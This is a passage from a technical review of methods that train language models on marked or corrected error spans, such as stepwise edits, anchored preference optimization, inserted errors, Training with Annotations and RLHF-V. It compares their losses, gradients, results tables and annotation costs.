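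In one comparison, Gu and colleagues found that SePO did worse than ordinary DPO on factual accuracy. SePO's choice of tokens may not explain the whole shortfall, since its loss also omits the reference model and divides by the number of selected tokens.

Researchers could test the weights directly by applying each method to Gu and colleagues' labelled answers and comparing the average weight on false and true sentences in the preferred responses. This would need no preference training beyond what some methods already use to compute their weights. Researchers would need to compare tokens with similar starting probabilities, because otherwise a method that merely gives unlikely tokens less weight could appear to detect errors. For GAW-PO, the comparison would have to use the rejected responses, where a working method should give true sentences the lower weights.

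## Building pairs by editing criticised passages

A reader who has the source document can often tell a false claim from an unfamiliar one, which weights computed from ordinary pairs cannot do. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had readers mark the passages they disliked and had the model rewrite those passages one at a time. They then trained the model to prefer each version to the one before it, so the two responses in a pair differ mainly in a passage a reader criticised.

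### From marked passages to pairs

CH-Wang and colleagues collected restaurant and business reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about each document, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the document in its prompt, wrote two answers to each question.

Four annotators read both answers and marked every span (a continuous stretch of text) that they particularly liked or disliked. For each span they ticked reasons from a list that the researchers had compiled from the comments of three earlier annotators. The 19 reasons for disliking a span include factual errors, misrepresenting the source, wordiness and disagreement, so only some of the disliked spans are false statements. The annotators marked 1,303 disliked spans in 277 responses, or 4.7 per response, and only 145 liked ones.

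Llama then received its own response, the marks with their reasons, and the document. Its instructions were to fix one disliked span per step and keep the length roughly the same, though it could change nearby words to keep the text coherent. An automatic check discarded sequences in which a step changed several places at once, and the model tried again. This produced 1,303 edits, one for each disliked span.

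A response with three disliked spans yields three pairs. In the first pair, the preferred response still contains two of the faults the annotator marked, and SFT on it would teach the model both. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) makes the more general point that people may improve a response only partly, so imitating the edited version can mislead a model even though that version is better than the original.

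### Why the remaining faults do little harm

A fault that the model has not yet fixed appears in both versions. Suppose the model wrote that Canberra was founded in 1927 and has two million people, both of which are wrong, and the first edit corrects only the year:

- Preferred: "Canberra, founded in 1913, has two million people"
- Rejected: "Canberra, founded in 1927, has two million people"

DPO makes 1913 more likely and 1927 less likely. Both versions contain the wrong population, but it follows a different year in each, so the upward and downward pushes on it cancel only approximately. If the model gives "two" a probability of 0.20 after 1913 and 0.22 after 1927, the pushes are +0.040 and −0.039. If both predictions rely on the same parameters, the remainder is 0.001, a fortieth of the push if only the preferred response contained the error.

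The order of the edits matters because faults shared by both responses cancel exactly only if they come before the first difference between the responses. CH-Wang and colleagues describe editing from left to right, which leaves the unfixed faults after the edit, where they cancel approximately. Editing from right to left would leave them before the edit, where they cancel completely. However, the prompt in the paper's appendix instructs the model to follow randomised numbers, so the data may contain unfixed faults both before and after edits.

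Faults that nobody marked also remain in every version. There are probably many of them, because annotators who read the same responses hardly ever marked the same spans. CH-Wang and colleagues attribute this to annotators leaving out faults that they would have agreed were faults if asked, rather than to real disagreement. Unmarked faults largely cancel out in the comparisons, but the researchers first ran SFT on the final versions, which reinforces those faults.

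Rewriting can also add new errors or habits of the rewriter, which training then rewards. In one printed example, about a restaurant's nachos, the rewritten passage is longer and adds general remarks about toppings. If most rewrites lengthen the text, a model trained on the pairs learns to write longer responses as well as more accurate ones.

### Time and results

Annotators took 455 seconds on average to mark and rank a pair of responses, compared with 419 seconds for ranking alone. Marking added only 9% to the time, probably because ranking two long answers already requires careful reading. With marking, each pair of responses yields about ten training pairs instead of one, although CH-Wang and colleagues caution that the training pairs may not all be equally useful.

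To compare the kinds of pairs, the researchers trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had four people judge the models' answers to 40 new prompts. They converted the 263 judgements into Elo scores, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. An automated judge based on GPT-4 compared answers to 138 prompts.

| Training | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
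| None | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on final versions | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary pairs (better answer over worse) | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edits only | 1525 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites (final version over original) | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

Human judges preferred stepwise edits to ordinary pairs by 169 points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The 95% interval for that lead is wide, from 4 to 247 points. The lead over full rewrites, where the model fixes all the marked spans at once, is only 22 points and is not statistically significant. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from full rewrites, which also take less compute.

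First edits did worse than an equal number of stepwise edits, though the human judgements are too few to establish the difference. The difference was clearer in GPT-4's judgements. First edits cover only one fault per response, while the stepwise sample includes later faults, so the variety of faults may matter as well as the size of each edit.

SFT on the final versions did not change the model's score, but training it to prefer those versions to the originals raised the score by 235 points. The benefit evidently came from the contrast between the two texts.

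The comparison with ordinary pairs is not entirely fair. The model trained on ordinary pairs started from the original Llama, while the models trained on edits started from a checkpoint that had already been through SFT on the final versions. That SFT stage did not improve the score on its own, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it may have made later training more effective. CH-Wang and colleagues also used different losses, choosing the best of four for each kind of pair using validation data. All the results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and the Elo scores do not correct for length.

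### Why small edits can break DPO

A small edit isolates the fault but leaves the two responses nearly identical. CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO on stepwise pairs can end in "catastrophic degeneration", but give no rate or example. They connect the degeneration to likelihood displacement, in which training against a rejected response also makes a similar preferred one less likely.

A small edit needs large probability changes at each edited token before DPO's push on the pair fades. With β at 0.1, the push falls to a tenth of its starting strength when the margin reaches about 29. Two unrelated responses of 300 tokens each can reach that margin if every preferred token gains 0.05 in log-probability and every rejected token loses 0.05. If an edit changes three tokens and the other tokens cancel out, each of the three positions must contribute almost 10. A new token that starts at a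 probability of 0.2 can gain at most 1.6, because its probability cannot exceed 1. The old token would then have to become about 3,600 times less likely. Changes that large can easily disturb the model's predictions for the surrounding text, which depend on the same parameters.

Later experiments with structured data show that DPO does not always fail on such pairs, but the risk of failure is still a reason for developers to choose a different loss. APO-down, one such loss, performed best on the validation data for all three kinds of edited pairs.

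### Anchored preference optimization

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, start from the fact that a preference label does not show whether the better response is good. Suppose preferred responses rate 8 out of 10, rejected ones 6, and the model's own answers 9. Making the preferred responses more likely would then make the model worse. Anchored preference optimization (APO) therefore lets the developer choose which way the preferred response should move. Let r_w and r_l be β times the change in the log-probability of the preferred and rejected responses since the start of training. The two main versions are

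- APO-zero: loss = −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)
- APO-down: loss = σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits cases where the preferred responses are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers the probability of both, but lowers the rejected one's more, which suits cases where the model's own responses are already better than the preferred ones.

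The same paper introduces contrastive revisions, or CLAIR, an earlier way of making pairs by editing. The model being trained writes the rejected response, and a stronger model revises it to produce the preferred one. In the printed example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes that two of five restaurants in a table are in Paris. GPT-4-turbo corrects this to three, but goes beyond fixing the error by adding a remark about the city's status as a culinary capital.

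D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table gives the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored 41.45% before this training.

| Source of pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, ranked by a judge | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| The model's own answers, ranked by a judge | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
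| CLAIR revisions by GPT-4-turbo | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answers over the model's | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for editing. GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred response in both, but training helped only when GPT-4-turbo revised the model's answer instead of writing a new one. In the bottom row, training could also reward irrelevant habits of GPT-4-turbo, the problem that Curci and colleagues describe for pairs from two fixed models.

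Each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the test itself, which inflates the results for all the methods. On a second set of questions, APO-zero's advantage over DPO with CLAIR pairs shrank from 7.1 points to 0.9. The two responses in a CLAIR pair are also much less alike than those in a stepwise edit. On average, they shared 43% of their combined distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two independent answers from the same model. The results therefore support revising responses to build pairs, but they do not test changes of only a few words.

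### Why APO-down copes better

APO-down was the worst choice for CLAIR pairs and the best for CH-Wang and colleagues' edits. The source of the edits may explain the difference. GPT-4-turbo's revisions were probably better than anything Llama would write, so raising their probability helped. In the stepwise data, Llama revised its own text, and most preferred versions still contained marked faults. Llama had also just been trained with SFT on the finished versions, so making the unfinished ones more likely had less benefit. This explanation fits the full rewrites less well, because their preferred responses were the finished versions.

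The gradient shows what the loss does to a nearly identical pair. Write δ(z) = σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 at z = 0 and approaches zero in both directions. A training step with APO-down is proportional to

β × [(δ(r_w − r_l) − δ(r_w)) × g_w − δ(r_w − r_l) × g_l]

At the start of training, r_w and r_l are both zero, so the two terms in front of g_w cancel and the step is −0.25 × β × g_l. This step pushes down only the rejected response, with half the coefficient DPO would apply to it. In the Canberra example, training directly lowers the probability of the old year, 1927, and at first the probability of 1913 rises only because that of 1927 falls.

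The effects of training on text before the edit no longer cancel out. Its tokens get a downward push with coefficient β × δ(r_w), which makes any errors left there slightly less likely, along with the correct text around them. The push weakens as the preferred response loses probability. With β at 0.1, a fall of 30 in the response's log-probability reduces the push to less than a fifth of its initial strength. Spread evenly over 400 tokens, that fall would make each token about 7% less likely.

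APO-down also gives little weight to pairs that the model ranks firmly the wrong way round. At a margin of −50, DPO's coefficient is close to its maximum of 0.1, while the coefficient on APO-down's comparison term is below 0.001. This could matter for stepwise edits, because CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that some intermediate versions are worse than the originals. A half-edited response can be inconsistent in style or purpose.

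These properties make APO-down gentler, but none of them keeps the preferred response's probability above a set level. The loss reaches its minimum only when both responses have become far less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* bases its protection on how improbable the rejected response has become, while APO-down responds to how far the probabilities have moved. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test which property prevented the degeneration, and they consider the right loss for edited pairs an open question.

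### Inserting errors instead of fixing them

The reverse construction damages a copy of a good response, then uses the original as the preferred response and the damaged copy as the rejected one. Errors already in the original usually remain in the copy, so they largely cancel out, as in stepwise editing, and nobody has to find them first.

*SeaPO* applies this construction to UltraFeedback. The model being trained rewrites each preferred response to add a factual or calculation error, a logical flaw, or a fabricated detail. *SeaPO* then trains the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a loss that needs only individual responses marked acceptable or unacceptable, not matched pairs. The table compares this with KTO on UltraFeedback's original responses.

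| Model and test | Before training | Original responses | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of 7 scores | 64.3 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 42.4 | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 47.2 | 46.8 | 56.5 |
| Llama3-8B, average of 7 scores | 57.3 | 58.4 | 60.9 |
| Llama3-8B, TruthfulQA | 36.2 | 38.9 | 55.0 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 28.0 | 28.1 | 25.8 |

The preferred responses come from the same dataset in both runs, so the gain comes from the new rejected responses. This could be because the inserted errors are clearer, because errors in the preferred responses now have a counterpart in the rejected ones, or both. Llama became much better at choosing true answers but worse at mathematics, and its score on the reasoning benchmark BBH fell from 68.5 to 62.9.

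*SeaPO* also found that training Qwen2.5-7B on more severe errors helped more, until the responses were almost entirely wrong. The average rose to 66.4 with minor errors, 67.4 with moderate ones and 68.5 with major ones. With almost entirely wrong responses it was 64.4, no better than before training. DPO worked nearly as well as KTO on the inserted errors, with an average of 69.4, and did not collapse.

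A model learns little from an inserted error it would never make. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore imitate the model's mistakes. Their models extract structured records from text, such as the relations between terms in a scientific paper. The preferred output is the correct set of records. For 60% of the pairs, they create the rejected output by counting which labels the model confuses after SFT, then swapping in a wrong label with a probability based on those counts. They also delete records, add false ones and change links between them. Experts supplied the other 40% of the pairs.

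Most tokens in these outputs are brackets, field names and other formatting. Only 20.0% of tokens in one dataset and 13.4% in the other determine whether an answer is correct. Identical formatting after the first difference cancels only in part, so DPO spends some of each step on tokens that don't matter. It gives no direct help with correct tokens before that point, even if the model still finds them unlikely. TAB-PO therefore adds a selective anchor:

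loss = DPO loss + λ × (average of −log π(t) over preferred tokens with probability below τ)

The extra term acts only on tokens that the model gives less than an 87% chance (τ = 0.87), and λ is set to 0.5. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on labelling messages between patients and clinicians (PV-Miner) and on finding relations in scientific text (SciERC). The F1 score combines the share of correct items that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

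| Training | PV-Miner, detailed labels (F1) | SciERC, relations (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.46 | 50.55 |
| SFT, then DPO | 75.81 | 51.06 |
| SFT, then DPO-Positive | 75.59 | 51.04 |
| SFT, then IPO | 6.25 | 50.50 |
| SFT, then TAB-PO | 80.62 | 56.63 |

DPO remained stable but gained little from the nearly identical pairs. DPO-Positive, which protects the likelihood of the response as a whole, did no better. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin, collapsed on PV-Miner but barely changed the result on SciERC, so the same loss can behave very differently on two sets of small edits.

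The selective anchor is safer here than it would be in ordinary preference data, because people had checked the preferred outputs, but its contribution is hard to isolate. Fodeh and colleagues report no run that uses the anchor without rejected outputs, so some of the gain may come from extra SFT on difficult tokens. They found that lowering τ to 0.25 cut a smaller model's score for broad PV-Miner labels from 80.49 to 61.58. But an anchor that seldom acts should behave much like DPO, which scored 74.80 with that model, so something else probably contributed to the drop.

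### Training on the edit alone

If the unedited text causes the instability, a developer can also leave it out of the loss. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for instructions about how a model should reason, such as a request to reason in Chinese. An editor finds the first place where the model breaks the instruction and replaces as little as possible, usually one or two tokens. The model continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats until the response complies. Training raises the probability of only the replacement tokens, and a penalty keeps the model's predictions for the rest close to the original ones.

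With Qwen3-32B, compliance rose from 13% to 87%. SFT on the same corrected texts, with every token in the loss, reached only 40.3%, so the difference comes mainly from what the loss covered. However, accuracy on a set of olympiad mathematics problems fell from 61% to 57%, while SFT left it at 61%.

This method doesn't reward faults in the surrounding text, and because it uses no rejected response, it avoids the problem of nearly identical pairs. But it depends more on the editor, because a wrong replacement becomes the training target with nothing to offset it. Yakovleva and colleagues tested instructions that are easy to check, not factual claims, and left a comparison with DPO on the same edits to future work.

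## Datasets that mark or correct errors

An edited pair shows a model what to write in place of a faulty passage, while a mark shows only where the fault is. Large collections of marks already exist, though, because organisers of translation competitions pay people to find errors in the entries. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) trained translation models directly on such marks, without corrections or paired responses.

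Zhang and colleagues used about 28,000 translations from English into German and 31,000 from Chinese into English, roughly ten per source text, from WMT, a yearly translation competition. Professional translators mark the errors in each entry and record each error's type and severity under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Marked errors make up 11.0% of the tokens in an average German translation and 13.6% in an average English one.

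### How Training with Annotations treats each token

The method, Training with Annotations (TWA), adds up a loss over each translation:

- error span: −|w| × log(1 − P)
- sound token before the first error: −log p
- sound token after the first error: 0

Here p is a token's probability and P is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the span. The weight |w| is 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. Every error span counts, including those after the first. A translation without marks gets the ordinary SFT loss throughout.

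Suppose a reader marks only the year as wrong in "The capital is Canberra, founded in 1927, and has many parks". TWA makes the words before 1927 more likely and the year less likely, and it does not train on the words about parks. Those words follow a date that the trained model should no longer write, so Zhang and colleagues expect them to be irrelevant at best. Mask-DPO would still train on them. The TWA loss does not identify 1913 as the right year, so 1913 becomes more likely only because 1927 becomes less likely.

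Zhang and colleagues penalise the span as a whole because some of its tokens may be harmless. In their example, a translation says "a blessing in disguise" where the source means "adversity", and "disguise" is two tokens, "dis" and "guise". The second is harmless because it naturally follows the first. If the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.3 and "guise" 0.99, the penalty for a major error applies a push of −1.48 to the logit of "dis" but only −0.02 to that of "guise". Penalising each token separately would give −1.5 and −4.95, so the harmless token would get the larger penalty.

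The penalty also weakens as an error becomes unlikely. For a single marked token, the push on its logit is |w| × p, whereas DPO's downward push grows as p falls. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the penalty with log P, which keeps growing, results were much worse in both languages.

### Where the improvement comes from

The table compares versions of TWA against SFT and DPO on the same competition entries. For DPO, Zhang and colleagues added up the severity scores in each translation and paired translations of the same text that had different totals. MetricX (lower is better) and COMET (higher is better) are automatic measures of translation quality.

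| Training | German, MetricX | German, COMET | English, MetricX | English, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.203 | 0.429 | 4.938 | 0.066 |
| DPO | 3.792 | 0.455 | 4.072 | 0.113 |
| SFT on all tokens | 3.573 | 0.481 | 4.253 | 0.255 |
| SFT on sound tokens only | 3.488 | 0.487 | 4.120 | 0.283 |
| The same, with error spans penalised | 3.325 | 0.495 | 4.088 | 0.284 |
| Full TWA | 2.944 | 0.507 | 4.091 | 0.277 |

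SFT on all the text, including the errors, improved the German MetricX score by 0.63, since the entries were better on average than the model's translations before training. Full TWA improved it by another 0.63. Of this further gain, 0.09 came from dropping the errors from the loss, 0.16 from penalising them, and 0.38 from also leaving the correct text after the first error out of the loss. That last step did not help in English, where most of the gain over SFT came from dropping the errors.

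Ignoring the text after an error also filters for quality, because a translation with an early error contributes much less to the loss than a flawless one. This may explain part of the German gain. When Zhang and colleagues added human reference translations to the data, SFT on only the references and error-free entries scored 2.950 in German, close to TWA's 2.882. In English, the two methods had almost the same COMET score.

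The comparison with DPO is less informative. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of building the pairs, but they used one learning rate for all methods. Many rejected entries were probably better than the model's own translations, and DPO also did harm under that condition in the delta learning experiments. No human judged the trained models' translations, and MetricX was trained on the same WMT marks. COMET was not trained on them, and it ranks the methods in the same order in German.

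### Corrected image descriptions

In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators found and corrected the false segments in about 1,400 responses from Muffin, a model that answers questions about images. The corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

The corrected response is the preferred one and the original is the rejected one. In DPO's margin, Yu and colleagues replace each response's log-probability with a weighted average:

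(sum of log p over unchanged tokens + 5 × sum of log p over corrected tokens) / N

N is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones. In the original response, the "corrected" tokens are the ones the annotator replaced. If 8 of 80 tokens changed, they carry 36% of the total weight instead of 10%. An error the annotator overlooked appears in both responses, so its effects largely cancel, as in stepwise editing. However, even an identical opening doesn't cancel exactly if the correction changes the length, because of the division by N.

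Human judges found hallucinations in 74.7% of Muffin's responses to 146 test prompts. SFT on questions about images lowered the rate to 65.1%, and adding ordinary DPO on the corrections lowered it to 57.5%. Giving the corrected segments extra weight in DPO brought it to 55.5%, a difference of only three responses. The weighted version made fewer errors about positions than ordinary DPO but more about numbers. The corrections seem to help more than the weighting. Training on 200 of them reduced hallucinations about as much as training on a set of rankings roughly ten times as large, although the two datasets differ in more than the type of feedback.

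### What later work on images changed

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human correctors with openly available models. The model being trained writes several responses, and another model splits each into single claims. A labelling model then checks each claim as a yes-or-no question. The response with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one, though it can still contain false claims.

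Even so, these pairs worked better than the human corrections. LLaVA 1.5 mentioned objects that were not in the image in 28.5% of its descriptions after training on the RLHF-V data, and in 10.1% after training on the new pairs. The rate was 25.7% when the paired responses did not come from the same model under the same conditions, so much of the advantage seems to come from the source of the responses. The RLHF-V annotators had corrected text from a different model, Muffin. *MiniCPM-V* (2024), which presents a small image model, used the automatic method to build 6,000 pairs.

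Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, also used corrections but changed the order of training. They argue that DPO cannot teach a correction to which the reference model gives almost no probability, because the training signal weakens before the model becomes likely to generate it. They therefore had GPT-4V make minimal revisions to the model's responses, trained the model on the revisions and reference answers with SFT, and then applied DPO. Their model, trained on 4,800 examples, produced fewer hallucinations than one trained on 16,000 with an earlier method.

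The SFT stage reinforces any error that GPT-4V leaves uncorrected. It could also teach the model to describe more than it can see. In the RLHF-V experiments, SFT on 1,200 descriptions written entirely by GPT-4V raised the hallucination rate from 55.5% to 75.3%. Minimal revisions should make this less likely because they stay close to the model's own level of detail.

### Separate rewards for separate errors

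The idea of training on marked errors is older than these methods. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used reinforcement learning with three reward models, each trained on one type of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, scored for each part of a sentence
- false or unverifiable facts, scored for each sentence
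- missing information, scored once for the whole response

The factual reward model adds 0.5 after each sentence it classifies as correct and subtracts 0.5 after each one it classifies as false. A false sentence therefore lowers the reward at that point even if the rest of the answer is excellent.

In human comparisons of long answers to questions, this method beat reinforcement learning with a single preference score in 30.5% of cases, lost in 24.5%, and tied in the rest. The separate reward models were also easier to train. The one for missing information ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, while the model trained on overall preferences ranked 57.2% correctly on its own task.

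The rewards conflicted. Without the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens as the policy copied long passages from the source documents. Without the factual reward, answers became more direct but contained many hallucinations. A developer who penalises only one type of error may therefore get more of another.

### Resources beyond translation and images

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these sources of corrections for general assistants. Three to five people commented on each of 81,642 responses to questions about general topics, science, programming and languages other than English. Separate editors then revised 14,461 responses in line with the comments. The editors received no marked spans, but comparing the original and revised responses would show what they changed.

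The data also include 3,274 pairs of human edits, one good and one bad. The bad edits may not improve the response because the editor followed personal opinion instead of the comments.

Wang and colleagues used the data to train one model that criticises answers and another that edits them. After SFT, the editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the comments named clear faults. They suspect this happened because human edits keep most of the original text, so copying it already gives a low loss on most tokens. They stopped the copying with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to prefer good edits to bad or missing ones.

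*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to score every sentence of an existing preference dataset for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. Its loss weights sentences by these scores and pairs the best sentences of the preferred response with the worst of the rejected one. The number of pairs equals the number of sentences in whichever response has fewer. The loss can therefore leave out a false sentence in the preferred response only if that response has more sentences than the rejected one. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method won 27.0% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 25.9% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

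Recent work on marked errors has focused more on evaluation. WMT has replaced MQM with a simpler scheme that records the severity of errors but not their type (*Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, 2026). *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) used the 2025 competition data to test how well models agree with human annotators. *JuICE* (2026) is a benchmark for judge models, with marked cultural and linguistic errors in responses for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh.

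| Data | Unit marked | Marked by | Size | Domain | Correction included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2020–21, used by Zhang and colleagues | Span, with type and severity | Professional translators | About 59,000 translations | Translation | No |
| WMT 2025, used by Almaghout and colleagues | Span, with severity | Human annotators | 14 language pairs | Translation | No |
| RLHF-V, Yu, Yao and colleagues | Segment | Human annotators | About 1,400 responses | Images | Yes |
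| Yang, Luo and colleagues | Sentence | GPT-4V | 4,800 examples | Images | Yes, by GPT-4V |
| QA-Feedback, Wu and colleagues | Part of sentence, sentence or whole response | Crowd workers | About 3,350 responses | Questions about documents | Yes |
| HelpSteer3 edits, Wang and colleagues | Whole response, with comments | Human annotators | 14,461 edited responses | General, science, code, multilingual | Yes |
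| HelpSteer-2D, Li and colleagues | Sentence, on five aspects | GPT-4o | Based on the HelpSteer2 dataset | General | No |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Liked or disliked span, with reasons | Four annotators | 277 responses, 1,303 disliked spans | Questions about documents | Yes, by the model |

### Cost and disagreement over boundaries

Wu and colleagues report that marking errors and comparing responses each took about six minutes per question, but marking covered one response, while comparison covered four and produced six pairs. Writing a full answer took about 15 minutes. HelpSteer3's procedure takes more labor than either kind of feedback alone, since several people comment on a response before another edits it.

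In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had translators revise automatic error marks instead of starting from scratch, to improve the quality of the marks. Agreement with carefully revised human marks rose slightly. Revising also took 12% less time than marking from scratch for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German.

Annotators often disagree about where an error begins and ends. Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Human annotators scored 0.51 when the researchers counted any overlap between two spans as a match, and 0.43 when the researchers compared the spans character by character. Agreement was lower for minor errors than for major ones. The four language models tested scored between 0.27 and 0.39 on the character-by-character comparison. The models also gave wrong positions for at least 80% of the spans they quoted,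 so the researchers had to find the quoted words in the text themselves.

TWA tolerates some of this disagreement. If the probabilities are 0.9 for "founded", 0.95 for "in" and 0.2 for the year, the push on the year is −1.0 when an annotator marks only "1927" as a major error and about −0.8 when another marks "founded in 1927". The push on "founded" changes from +0.1 to −0.1. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by converting spans into labels for whole sentences or parts of sentences, on which their workers agreed reasonably well.

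### Errors that annotators miss

A missed error can do more harm than a misplaced boundary. If nobody marks 1927 and it comes before the first marked error, TWA trains on it as if it were correct and applies a push of +0.8 to its logit, with no rejected response to offset it. A missed error after the first marked one has no direct effect. In a corrected pair, the rejected response mostly offsets the push on a missed error.

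Such oversights are common even among professionals. When the translators in Riley and colleagues' study reviewed their own earlier marks, they added errors equal to 30% to 41% of the number first marked and deleted only about a tenth of the original marks. When they reviewed a colleague's work, they added 55% to 59%. Some additions may have come from translators changing their minds about what counts as an error, but agreement between separate groups of annotators rose after these reviews, which suggests that many of the additions were real errors.

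Annotators also mark correct text as wrong. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), experts checked a sample of spans that crowd workers had marked as errors in hotel descriptions and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that workers marked claims they could not quickly find in a long source text. Training a model to avoid the marked spans would make it less likely to produce true statements.

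*JuICE* guards against false marks by keeping a span only if every human validator agrees that it is wrong. It also has two language models propose spans to catch errors that people miss. Requiring unanimous agreement suits a benchmark, but it would be risky for TWA because a real error that one validator rejects would count as error-free text.

### Faults that no span contains

When a translation omits something, MQM annotators can mark the missing content in the source text, but the translation has no words to penalise. If the omission were the only error, a loss like TWA's would train the model to reproduce the whole incomplete translation. Automatic annotators are little help so far. In Almaghout and colleagues' tests, human annotators reached an agreement of 0.36 on omissions, while three of the four models scored 0.15 or lower.

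Wu and colleagues handled omissions by having workers mark which sentences in the source documents the answer should have used. They turned these marks into comparisons between whole answers and trained the third reward model on those comparisons. When they left that reward out, answers became shorter and less complete.

Corrections can also add missing content, as some HelpSteer3 edits do. The added text appears only in the preferred response, so DPO would reward it directly. But DPO would also reward length, as with the longer rewrites in stepwise editing. Editors made programming answers 782 characters longer on average, probably by adding comments, explanations and code for unusual cases.
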